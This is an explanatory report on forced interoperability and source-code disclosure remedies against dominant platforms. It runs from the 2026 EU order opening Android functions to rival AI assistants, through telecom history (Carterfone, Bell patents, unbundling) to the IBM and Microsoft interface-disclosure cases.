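# Forced interoperability and source-code disclosure as remedies against dominant platforms, and their use for AI services

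## What do these duties require, and what problem do they address?

Android users can wake Gemini, Google's AI assistant, by saying "Hey Google", even when the screen is off. They cannot wake a rival assistant in the same way, because Google reserves the phone's always-on listening function for its own services.

*A big win for Android interoperability* describes how the Open Home Foundation, the organisation behind the household-device program Home Assistant, complained about this limit to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, ended in July 2026 with a binding order to open the function and ten others to competitors. Google is contesting the order in court, according to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026).

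The Android order is one of a group of legal duties that require a dominant company to open part of its product to outsiders. Courts and regulators have imposed such duties on telephone companies and software makers, and since 2025 regulators have applied them to platforms that carry AI services. Most aim at interoperability, the ability of separately made products to work together by exchanging data or calling each other's functions. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the law behind the Android order, uses a demanding definition, under which products must work with one another "in all the ways in which they are intended to function". The Android case concerns vertical interoperability, the connection between a platform and the products that run on it. Horizontal interoperability connects competing products of the same kind, such as two messaging services.

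### Three sources of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when leaving a product is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when a rival is better. It can come from network effects, switching costs or control of distribution, and a duty that addresses one of these may not affect the others.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes direct effects, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one, from indirect effects, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Suppose a service is worth its quality, in points, plus 0.1 point for each million people a user can reach through it. An incumbent with 90 million users gets 9 points from its size and an entrant with 10 million gets 1, so the entrant's quality must be 8 points higher just to match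 the incumbent's total value. If the two services connect, users of either can reach all 100 million people. Both services then get 10 points from reach, and the entrant can offer more value with any lead in quality.

Customers in this example would not leave the incumbent on their own, even if the entrant's quality were 5 points higher. A user who switched alone would drop from 9 points of reach to 1, losing more than the better quality adds. If all 90 million switched together, each would be 6 points better off, but nobody can count on the rest to follow. Klemperer notes that compatibility often cancels the advantage of a large installed base, so large firms may prefer to stay incompatible.

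Switching costs affect each customer separately. Klemperer traces them to any investment a customer has made in one seller that the customer would have to repeat with another, such as learning a program. Suppose a business could save 50 a month by moving to a rival service, but the move would cost 900 in staff time. The savings would take 18 months to cover that cost. An export format that cut the cost to 100 would shorten this to 2 months. A business that plans only a year ahead would count 600 in savings, so it would be worth switching only with the export format. The format also limits what the incumbent can charge. If the rival were equally good, the incumbent could charge this customer up to 75 a month more than the rival before switching paid off within the year, but only about 8 more with the format in place.

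Economists disagree about how much harm lock-in causes. Sellers who expect to profit from captive customers compete hard to win them, for instance with introductory offers, and in the simplest models the early discounts exactly offset the later overcharges. But in most models, according to Klemperer, lock-in raises profits and lowers welfare, though he conceded in 2005 that there was little convincing empirical evidence. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, treat incompatibility as the condition under which both network effects and switching costs bind customers to a seller.

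Most people carry one phone, and whoever controls its operating system decides what an assistant on it can do. That company could prevent a rival's assistant from responding to a spoken name, even if the customer faced no switching costs and the rival already had a copy of all the customer's data. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, compares this control over distribution with internet search, where Google paid phone makers, browser companies, mobile carriers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default, and rivals lost the queries they needed to improve.

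### Which kind of lock-in fits AI assistants

The second worked example fits AI assistants better than the first. Someone who asks an assistant to draft a letter gains nothing directly from the millions of others who use the same one, so the 0.1 point per million users would be close to zero. They may still gain indirectly. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (Stucke and Ezrachi) describes a loop in which more use brings in more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more use. Connecting two assistants would not cancel that advantage, because it comes from what the company has learned. A telephone network's advantage comes from the number of people its users can reach, so connecting it to a rival does cancel it.

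The size of the switching costs is less clear. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, call them negligible because 82% of the 170 active users who answered this part of their survey used two or more assistants. However, they recruited mainly through technology forums and inferred the low switching costs from respondents' use of several products. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users, weighted to resemble the AI-using public. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% split their tasks between platforms. Zou, who works at the company Profound, also points out that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files build up with one provider and make leaving harder.

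*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) makes the same argument about assistants with long memories: a user who leaves has to teach the new assistant everything again, and the loss may be personal as well as practical. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will transfer records and redo settings for users who switch, so lock-in that depends only on this work will disappear. That seems right for records an agent can reach, but an agent cannot transfer what the old provider withholds, so export rights would matter more if the prediction is correct. The example's 900 is probably too high for an occasional user and too low for a firm that has built its work around one assistant.

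Distribution matters as well as switching costs, but its effect is easy to overstate. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%, so Google's control of Android had not made Gemini the leader. Scott Morton worries about the next stage, as assistants begin to act inside other apps and depend more on functions that the operating system controls.

### The range of duties, from lightest to heaviest

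An order to "open up" can mean very different things, which four terms help distinguish. Data portability is a user's ability to take their data out of one service and use it in another. An API (application programming interface) is the documented set of calls that one program makes to use another. Source code is the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with code to run them, make up a working AI model.

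| Duty | What the company provides | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | A copy of the user's own records | The user can load them into another service |
| Published interface specifications | A description of how to communicate with the program, without its inner workings | A rival can build a product that connects |
| Live access on equal terms | A working connection as good as the one its own products have | A rival can offer the same functions, equally fast |
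| Sharing of the platform's own data | Records gathered from the platform's users at large | A rival can improve its product |
| Code shown to a regulator | Source code, for inspection | Officials can examine how the product works |
| Code licensed to rivals | Source code and permission to use it | Licensees can build on it |
| Code published | Source code, to everyone | Anyone can study it, and reuse it if the licence allows |

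Hovenkamp (2023), in *Antitrust Interoperability Remedies*, calls portability "static" interoperability and real-time exchange "dynamic". An exported file is out of date the next day, while live access has to keep working, which gives the company many chances to make it slow or awkward to use. The Android order shows how much detail a regulator has to add to a requirement of "access". Google must provide the connections free of charge, document them fully, let developers test them, and offer new functions to rivals as soon as its own services get them.

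Sharing the platform's own data goes further, because the company must hand over data it gathered from all its users, not only from the user who is leaving. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes a second order that requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search providers from January 2027, at a price set by formula.

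The table ranks duties by how much the company gives up, but this is a poor guide to how much competitors gain. The clearest example is inspection by a regulator, which gives rivals nothing to build with. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. *Article 74* gives a similar power, under specific conditions, to the authorities that supervise AI products on the market. Licensing does give rivals something to build with, and Hovenkamp counts compelled sharing of intellectual property among interoperability remedies. Publication reaches the most people and is the hardest to reverse, because a court can end a licence but cannot recall copies already made.

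With AI, a duty to disclose source code may not cover the valuable part. A competitor who received a model's code without its weights would still have to train the model, at great expense. A competitor who received the weights without the training data and training code could run the model but could not retrace how the developer made it. Stucke and Ezrachi report that criticism of Llama 2, a model that Meta released for others to download and described as open source. Customers who use a model through an API receive only answers to their requests, and see none of the code, training data or weights.

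### Remedies after a violation and rules in advance

A court that finds a company broke competition law can impose any of these duties as a remedy. They are behavioural remedies, which govern how the company must act, whereas structural remedies, such as a forced sale, change what it owns. Hovenkamp prefers compelled interoperability to break-up in many cases, because it can restore competition without destroying the large network that made the platform useful. He thinks it rarely suits products that are not dominant.

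A legislature can instead write the duty into law in advance, so that nobody has to prove a violation first. The Digital Markets Act does this for gatekeepers, companies that the Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach users. The duties apply within six months after the Commission lists a service. A specification decision, which sets out how a particular gatekeeper must meet a particular duty, carries no fine and makes no finding about past conduct.

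Speed is the main argument for acting in advance. Scott Morton writes that case-by-case enforcement can take a decade to produce a remedy, and Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. The argument against is that a general rule can reach conduct that harms nobody. Hovenkamp made that objection to the proposed American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which he thought would force companies to connect ordinary competitive products, at considerable cost and with no gain in competition. Advance rules are also not always quick. Google had to comply with the Digital Markets Act from March 2024, but the deadline for most of the Android changes is August 2027.

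### The layers of an AI service

Whichever route the law takes, it must specify which part of the service the company has to open. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) lists at least five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. For an assistant on a phone, the operating system is another layer because it sits between the application and the user. A dominant firm can shut others out at each layer, by different means.

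Chips are the bottom layer. Stucke and Ezrachi put Nvidia's share of specialised AI chips at about 80% in 2024, when demand exceeded supply, so Nvidia's choice of which customers to supply first could affect who could train a model at all. The next layer is the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Stucke and Ezrachi report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two thirds of that market in 2021. These companies also develop AI models, so they can raise the costs of customers that compete with them. Data are another bottleneck, because a company with a popular service collects training material that an entrant cannot easily buy.

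The next layer consists of model providers, companies that develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them or build products on them. A provider could favour its own applications over those of its customers. Stucke and Ezrachi add that customers may find it hard to leave once a model has adapted to their users' style and preferences. A firm can exclude rivals in the application layer by withholding the user's accumulated history, and in the operating system by restricting which functions an outside assistant may call, including the wake word.

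Frost and colleagues find that the big listed American AI companies were active in two layers on average in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier of model development but sell little computing power or cloud capacity to others, and they have been getting their own capacity through partnerships and investment deals. An order that opens Android to their assistants does not change their dependence on other firms for that capacity.

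## What did forced connection achieve in telecommunications?

Regulators opened telephone networks long before they turned to digital platforms, and economists have measured several of the results. For much of the twentieth century, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the US telephone system. AT&T's operating companies carried the calls, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. The working paper *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones in 1956. Western Electric made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment.

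### Attaching equipment to the network

In 1959 Thomas Carter's Dallas company began selling the Carterfone, a cradle that linked an ordinary telephone handset to a two-way radio. AT&T's tariff, its published terms of service, forbade customers to connect any device it had not supplied. Carter had sold about 3,500 Carterfones by 1966, but History of Computer Communications recounts that AT&T's Bell System and another carrier, General Telephone, threatened to cut off customers who used them. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the tariff question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator.

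AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found no adequate evidence for either claim and struck down the whole ban, not only its application to the Carterfone. Customers could now attach any device that did not harm the company's operations or make the network less useful to others. Carriers could still exclude harmful devices, set reasonable technical standards, and revise those standards as the network improved. Anyone whose device no longer complied would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

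AT&T used this freedom to keep control of the connection. Its replacement tariffs, which the FCC considered in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), let outside equipment connect only through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged for. Objectors told the FCC that the tariffs also banned every customer-owned unit for network signalling, harmful or not, which was the kind of blanket assumption that the Carterfone ruling had rejected. The FCC let the tariffs take effect anyway, so a business that bought a rival's switchboard still had to rent the protective device from AT&T.

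State regulators resisted too. When the FCC declared in 1974 that its rules on attachments overrode theirs, North Carolina's utilities commission appealed and other states joined it, according to History of Computer Communications. The states lost their appeal. In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration scheme, known as Part 68, which removed the need for AT&T's protective device. Manufacturers had to show by testing that their equipment stayed within set limits on properties such as voltage and signal power. Registered equipment could then plug directly into a standard socket. Court challenges delayed parts of the scheme until 1977, and some carriers were still trying to keep the old ban. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1977) considered the case of one such carrier, Puerto Rico's telephone company, after the FCC refused to let it prohibit all customer-owned equipment.

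Almost two decades passed between Carter's first sales and a working right of attachment. The effect on competition is hard to isolate. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts Western Electric's share of the equipment market at 82% in the early 1970s, so the ruling had not ended its dominance by then. However, that figure includes exchanges and other equipment that AT&T bought for itself, which a right of attachment could not affect. It also predates Part 68, the registration scheme that later let households and offices choose their own telephones, answering machines and modems without asking the carrier.

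### Opening the patents

In 1949 the government had tried a different approach to Western Electric's dominance, suing to separate the manufacturer from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up. In 1956 the parties settled by consent decree, a court order with negotiated terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that the judge had heard no testimony and decided no disputed question.

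In return for keeping Western Electric, AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge, license later ones at reasonable royalties, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. AT&T itself had proposed compulsory licensing at reasonable royalties in 1954. As the settlement took shape, its share price rose about 11% more than expected from market movements, so investors evidently did not see the terms as a threat. Once the terms were likely, AT&T also began delaying publication of pending patents so that they would miss the cut-off date and still earn royalties.

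Watzinger and colleagues measured the licences' effect by comparing 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Inventors who built on a Bell patent had to cite it even when the licence was free, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent 0.020 more times a year than the comparison predicted, a 17% increase on a base of 0.115.

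Citations are a noisy measure because patent examiners add some of them, but four companies provide a good check on the result. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree, and ITT had a patent pool with Bell. None of the four cited Bell patents more often after 1955. If Bell's fields had just become more popular, these companies' citations of Bell patents should have risen too.

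Young and small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, against 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price but preferred to trade patents, which suited large companies that had some to offer. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional inventions at up to $5.8 billion, an upper limit because the method assumes that nobody would have made any of them without the licences.

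Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, even though 42% of the licensed patents belonged to it. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reports the same pattern. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now use Bell's patents for free, but it had hardly anyone to sell to. Bell did not control the customers in other industries, so the patents were useful there to anyone who could build on them.

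Legal permission alone was not always enough to spread a technology. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952 and ran symposia to teach engineers from other companies how to use transistors. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that the licences and the teaching both helped the transistor spread, but that a later cut in royalties had no further effect. This is slightly at odds with the 17% increase from free licences. One possible explanation is that the transistor was already available with expert help, whereas a small firm that wanted another Bell patent had to negotiate for it.

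In 1984, after a second lawsuit, the government got the break-up it had failed to get in 1956. It separated the local operating companies from Western Electric and the long-distance business. Within two years, Western Electric's share of the former Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% to 58%. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that US patenting in the affected technologies rose by 19% relative to similar technologies (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its number of top inventions did not fall. The settlement also obliged the local companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, so the gain came from a break-up combined with a duty to connect and does not show that only structural remedies work.

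### Renting out parts of the network

Equal access let a long-distance carrier reach AT&T's former customers, but a company offering local service still needed a wire into each home. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local incumbents to lease parts of their networks to competitors, a duty called unbundling. In 2000 the European Union imposed a similar duty for the local loop, the line between a customer's premises and the nearest exchange. Both duties were statutory, and in *Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court declined to treat a breach of the American duty as an antitrust violation.

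A right to rent is worth little if the owner can name any price. The FCC therefore told state regulators to base rents on total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC). This is what an efficient company would spend to provide that part of the network today, with the best available technology, plus a reasonable share of common costs such as administration. What the incumbent had actually spent did not count. In simplified form:

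Monthly rent = (annual capital cost + annual running cost) × (1 + mark-up for common costs) ÷ 12

Suppose a new loop costs $1,000 to build and lasts 20 years, and investors require a return of 10%. Equal annual payments of about $117 would cover both the cost and the return. Maintenance adds $24 a year and the mark-up is 10%, so the rent is about $13 a month. If the incumbent had paid $1,500 for the same loop in earlier years, the same calculation on its actual spending would give about $18. Incumbents saw the $5 difference as a loss the regulator had forced on them. Defenders of the formula replied that a competitive market would not repay outdated costs either, and the Supreme Court upheld the formula in 2002.

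A more serious objection concerns risk. Grajek and Röller (2012) review the theory in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*. An entrant can wait to see whether a new service succeeds and rent capacity only if it does, while the incumbent has to build before anyone knows. Suppose an upgrade costs 100 and has an even chance of bringing in 150 or 60. The average is 105, so the upgrade is worth building. If rivals can rent it at cost whenever it succeeds, and their competition cuts the incumbent's return from 150 to 100, the average drops to 80 and the incumbent does not build. A regulator could restore the incentive by setting the rent high enough for a successful upgrade to bring in at least 140, but it would have to know the odds of failure.

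Other theorists expect cheap access to increase investment in the long run. On the "ladder of investment" view, an entrant first rents lines, learns the market and builds up customers, then lays its own lines as the regulator raises the rent.

Grajek and Röller (2011) studied how access regulation affected investment by more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries over ten years, using an index that counted the legal measures giving entrants access. More access regulation was associated with less investment by incumbents and by individual entrants, though entrants' combined investment rose because there were more of them. They estimated the total loss at €16.4 billion, or roughly €1.6 billion a year. The result depends heavily on correcting for regulators' tendency to grant easier access after incumbents had invested more, which would hide any discouraging effect of access on investment.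 Without this correction, Grajek and Röller found no significant effect. They made no claim about consumer welfare. Slides for the paper state that Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, initiated and supported the work.

*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) covers more than 5,500 local exchanges belonging to the British incumbent, BT, from 2005 to 2009. At each exchange, an entrant could resell BT's broadband with little investment of its own, or install its own equipment and take over the line. The study found that the second kind of entry raised broadband take-up only in the early years, before the market matured. However, in a million speed tests from 2009, connections were considerably faster in areas with such entrants than in areas without them. The whole difference came from the entrants' customers, since BT's customers had no faster connections in those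 areas than elsewhere.

Nardotto and colleagues had no data on prices, and their funding came from a research chair sponsored by Orange, the French incumbent. They object to country-level studies like Grajek and Röller's because telecoms companies decide on investment area by area, and national totals mix too many influences together. The objection is fair, but their own study measures take-up and speed rather than investment, so it doesn't settle whether access discouraged investment. An entrant can make an old copper line faster without giving anyone a reason to replace it with fibre, so access could have improved service on the existing network while slowing construction of the next one.

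Most other evidence on take-up agrees with the early British result. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, found that line leasing raised household broadband adoption in five of six studies. But in Britain, cable, which had no duty to share its network, raised take-up more than unbundling did, including in the later years. Compelled access therefore adds less where a second network exists. American regulators drew a similar conclusion and withdrew the unbundling duty from broadband in 2003, while Europe kept it. Whether the investment argument holds for AI models depends on who bears the risk of building them.

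British regulators had to control discrimination against rivals as well as price. Several disputes arose over discrimination by BT before 2005, when it agreed to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, that served rivals and BT's own retail business alike. Nardotto and colleagues report no discrimination claims in the years that followed.

### Keeping a telephone number

All these duties help a rival to offer a service, whereas number portability helps customers to leave their carrier. They keep their number, so they do not have to give every contact a new one. Portability requires no access to the old carrier's lines. When someone calls a number that has moved, the network looks up the number's current carrier in a shared database and routes the call there.

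The United States made toll-free 800 numbers portable in 1993, so firms that had advertised their number could change carrier without losing it. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T cut its prices for toll-free contracts as the numbers became portable. Lock-in had therefore kept prices up in this market, which is useful evidence in the dispute over how much harm it causes.

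Mobile carriers lobbied and litigated against the same duty to let customers keep their numbers, and won several delays before it took effect for them in November 2003. Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that prices then fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. These effects were modest, but the duty removed only one obstacle to switching, and a customer might still face a long contract or a phone that worked on only one network.

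### Instant messaging and a duty that never took hold

In 2001 the FCC tried to apply to software the kind of interconnection requirement it used for telephone networks. AOL, then the largest American internet provider, was merging with the media and cable company Time Warner. AOL also ran the leading instant-messaging services and had repeatedly blocked rivals' attempts to exchange messages with its users. Its lead in messaging rested on a direct network effect, in which each new user made the service more useful to the others.

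The FCC approved the merger on condition that AOL Time Warner would not offer advanced messaging services, such as video, over its cable lines until its messaging worked with competitors'. The company could meet this requirement by adopting an industry standard or signing agreements with rivals, and it could ask for release if circumstances changed. The condition did not cover ordinary text messaging, where AOL had its advantage. AOL could therefore comply without opening its network, as long as it did not offer the advanced services, and it kept the network closed.

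In August 2003 the FCC lifted the condition, after Microsoft and Yahoo had gained users with their own closed networks. Social networks and smartphone messaging later drew people away from all three, and AOL closed its messenger in 2017. Opponents of forced connection can point out that AOL lost its lead without it. But users in those years often had to run several programs at once to reach their friends, and the services that replaced those programs were mostly closed too. The episode is weak evidence for or against compelled messaging interoperability, because AOL never had to provide it.

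### From telephone lines to software

The telephone record's most useful lesson for software concerns incentives. AT&T kept finding a new point of control when it lost an old one. When it gave up its ban on attachments, it required its own protective device, and it kept its customers even after giving up its patents. An operating-system owner would be in much the same position if it published an interface but reserved the best functions for its own assistant. The harm test from Carterfone also transfers fairly easily, since the platform would have to show that a particular connection does damage.

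Enforcement is harder to transfer to software. Telephone sockets stayed the same for decades, and an engineer could measure a device's voltage and signal power in a laboratory and expect the results to hold for as long as the device lasted. A software company can change an interface overnight, and a rival's product may stop working even if nobody intended it to. The Carterfone ruling let carriers revise their standards and left equipment makers to keep up. That was tolerable when networks changed slowly, but the same rule in software would let a dominant company wear down its rivals by constantly revising its interfaces.

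Access to software is also harder to price. Local loops could be counted and had a construction cost, so regulators could argue about whether one should rent for $13 or $18. Letting one more program call a software interface costs the interface's owner very little, while the cost of designing, securing and maintaining the interface is hard to divide among users. A regulator also has to judge whether a security restriction is necessary, and usually depends on the company's own engineers to do so. AT&T made a similar argument about the safety of its network, but the FCC could check that claim by testing the device.

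## What happened when IBM and Microsoft had to disclose their interfaces?

The problem of changing interfaces arose with IBM's mainframes long before Windows. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of machines that could run the same programs and use the same disk and tape drives. Other manufacturers began to sell storage devices and processors that plugged into IBM systems, so they depended on connections that IBM designed and could change with each new model.

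IBM had published the operating details of System/360 well before delivery. Raines (1984), in *Common Market Competition Policy as a Strategic Planning Issue for Transnational Firms*, reports that IBM gave up this practice as it came to dominate the market. With the next family, System/370, it released a new machine's details only when the machine shipped, as much as 18 months after the announcement. Until then, customers hesitated to buy a rival's equipment because nobody could promise that it would work with the next IBM computer. IBM's data-processing revenue in Western Europe in 1983 was $10.6 billion, more than that of the next nine companies combined.

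Five of IBM's competitors complained to the European Commission, which began investigating in 1974 and sent IBM formal charges in December 1980. IBM replied that early disclosure would let others imitate its products without paying to develop them, and that its interfaces were valuable designs in their own right. *A Tale of Two EC Cases* (Vickers, 2008) describes how IBM's lawyers illustrated the argument about interfaces with diagrams of a Rubik's Cube, in which the invention is the way the pieces connect. Vickers had worked on IBM's defence as a junior economist.

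### IBM's 1984 undertaking

IBM and the Commission settled in August 1984, before the Commission reached a decision. IBM promised to give competitors in the European Community the interface information for new System/370 hardware within 120 days of announcing the product or when it became generally available, whichever came first. It would disclose software interfaces once they were reasonably stable. It would also explain enough of its networking system for other companies' computers to connect, and sell processors without bundled memory. IBM could charge a reasonable royalty for protected information and keep some internal connections secret that would have revealed how its products worked.

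If IBM announced a machine 18 months before shipping it, a maker of disk drives would have the details after 4 months and could spend the other 14 designing a compatible drive. Under IBM's earlier practice, it could not have started until the machine shipped. But the benefit depended on IBM continuing to announce products early. If a machine went on sale two months after its announcement, rivals would get no more time than before.

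IBM's chairman, John Opel, said the settlement required no significant change, according to *IBM to help others*, a news report from the time. Competitors were slow to use it. Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985) reported that IBM's Paris office had received no requests for more details of its new Sierra mainframes. The head of the Commission's computer competition division conceded that the undertaking might not be very useful at that stage. Both sides still extended it in December 1988, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted a joint statement calling it "an effective vehicle" for settling questions about connecting rival machines.

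Vickers writes that whatever market power IBM still had around 1980 soon disappeared as minicomputers and personal computers transformed the industry. The decline took longer in mainframes, where the US Justice Department still described IBM's power as "limited and diminishing" in a 1996 filing. The undertaking probably contributed little to the decline, because it helped companies sell equipment for IBM's mainframes, while the personal computer let customers do without a mainframe. IBM had hired Microsoft to supply the operating system for its own personal computer and left it free to license the product to other manufacturers, so control of the most important interface in computing passed to Microsoft.

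### The American judgment against Microsoft

In 2001 a US appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Microsoft had acted against middleware, which is software that runs on an operating system and on which other programs can run. If developers wrote programs for Netscape's web browser or Sun Microsystems' Java instead of Windows, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. The court threw out an order to break up the company and told a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, to find a remedy that better fit the proven violations.

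Microsoft settled with the federal government and some of the states. Other states refused to settle and sought more, including publication of the source code of the Internet Explorer browser, but won nearly identical terms. The judgments took effect in November 2002 and were due to last five years. Most of the terms barred Microsoft from using contracts or the design of Windows to keep rival middleware off new computers, but two required it to disclose interfaces.

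The first covered the APIs that Microsoft's own middleware used to work with Windows, so that a rival browser or media player could call the same functions. The second covered communications protocols, the rules for what two computers send each other, when, and in what form. Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its server software, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The judge expected server software to become the next potential rival to Windows, and did not want Microsoft to shut it out by giving its own servers a better connection to Windows PCs.

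The protocol duty was harder to defend. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, object that it had almost nothing to do with the conduct the government had proved, and that nobody had shown that many firms wanted the protocols. They concede that while Microsoft kept the protocols secret, few firms could have known whether they would be useful. Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, notes that the Justice Department's own report on monopoly law later cited the duty as an example of a challenging and controversial remedy.

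### Documenting what nobody had written down

Microsoft had never formally documented these protocols, even for its own engineers. Many of the rules existed only in Windows code, so someone had to find them and describe them well enough for an outsider to build a working product. Microsoft delivered the first 5,000 pages in August 2002.

A technical committee of three software experts checked the work at Microsoft's expense. Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third. The committee could investigate complaints and study the Windows source code, but it was not neutral, since it worked for the government and the states that had sued. Its staff tested the documents by trying to build a prototype of each protocol from them. Whenever an engineer got stuck because a document was wrong or incomplete, the committee sent Microsoft a report, ranked by importance. The number of unresolved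 reports became the main measure of Microsoft's compliance.

By the spring of 2006, the documentation had so many uncorrected problems that Microsoft stopped fixing them one at a time and agreed to rewrite much of it. Microsoft had 10 people working at least partly on compliance in July 2003, 210 in May 2006 and 630 by January 2008. The new version was more than 25,000 pages long. During the rewrite, Microsoft discovered several protocols in Windows that it had overlooked, and two consulting firms searched the code for others.

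The parties had expected the protocol documents to be finished by February 2003. In 2006 they agreed to extend Microsoft's duty to disclose its protocols by at least two years. In January 2008 Judge Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other terms to November 2009 as well, which some states had requested and the federal government had opposed. She found that Microsoft had been "overwhelmingly cooperative" but blamed it for an "inexcusable delay". In April 2009 the parties agreed to a further extension that kept the remaining terms in force until May 2011.

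As the deadlines moved, Microsoft cut its royalties several times, suspended them in 2006, and put the documents on its website free of charge in 2008. It also offered licensees hundreds of hours of technical help, testing events, and access to Windows source code. Some of these offers attracted few or no participants.

Four firms had taken licences from Microsoft by July 2003. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, counted 29 royalty-paying licensees by 2007, with 14 products on the market. Five years of work had improved the documents and produced a handful of useful products, but none of the 14 could have become an alternative to Windows as a base for other programs, which the disclosure duty was meant to make possible.

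### Why a rival server needed Windows protocols

The European case dealt directly with competition between work-group servers, which store an organisation's shared files, send documents to printers, and keep a directory of who may use what. When an employee logs in to a Windows PC, a server checks the password and determines which folders and printers that person can use. The PC and the server must follow the same protocols throughout.

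A rival could connect its server by other means, such as older industry-standard protocols or extra software on every PC. But Microsoft had built its most distinctive functions into Active Directory, a directory system that spread its work over many servers. These servers shared updates, so an employee added in one office could soon log in from another. A competitor's server could not fully join such a network unless its developers knew what Microsoft's servers sent to each other as well as to the PCs.

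Sun asked for this information in 1998 and Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by refusing, and by tying its media player to Windows. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to disclose "complete and accurate specifications" of the protocols that Windows servers used for file, print and directory services. The order covered communication between servers, which the American judgment did not, and any company that wanted to develop a competing server system could ask for the information.

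Microsoft objected that specifications would not be enough. In hearings before the EU's Court of First Instance in 2006, its engineer John Shewchuk showed a diagram in which a blue bubble surrounded the servers that ran Active Directory. Each server worked out its own map of the network and had to predict what the others would do if one failed. According to Shewchuk, they could do this efficiently only if they all used the same internal method. A rival's server inside the bubble would therefore need Microsoft's algorithms as well as its protocols.

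Andrew Tridgell, who had founded a free server program called Samba, replied that Microsoft's undisclosed protocols differed from other protocols only in being secret. In September 2007 the court upheld the Commission's order in case T-201/04, under a test that required exceptional circumstances. It found that Microsoft had not proved that disclosure would let rivals copy its product. Competitors needed only a general description of the mapping algorithm, the court found, and could write their own version.

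The ruling relied on the difference between an interface specification and source code, but Microsoft's argument shows that the two can't always be clearly separated. If two programs must independently make the same decision, a description of the messages between them may leave out something a rival needs. Page and Childers (2008), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision*, report that Microsoft's chief negotiator was prepared to disclose more than the specifications where a rival server would otherwise fail to work inside the bubble.

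### The dispute over price

The Commission had ordered Microsoft to disclose the protocols on reasonable terms but did not set a price. In July 2006 it fined Microsoft a further €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for about six months, because the documentation was still incomplete. In February 2008 it added €899 million because Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices until October 2007. Microsoft appealed the 2008 fine, and in 2012 the court upheld the finding but cut the fine to €860 million. The court took into account a 2005 letter in which the Commission had let Microsoft temporarily restrict open-source distribution of products that used the information.

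Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the interface information and 3.87% for a patent licence. It lowered both rates in May 2007, but only for sales in Europe. On 22 October 2007, a month after losing in court, it agreed with the Commission to supply the information for a single payment of €10,000 and to charge at most 0.4% of revenue for the patents.

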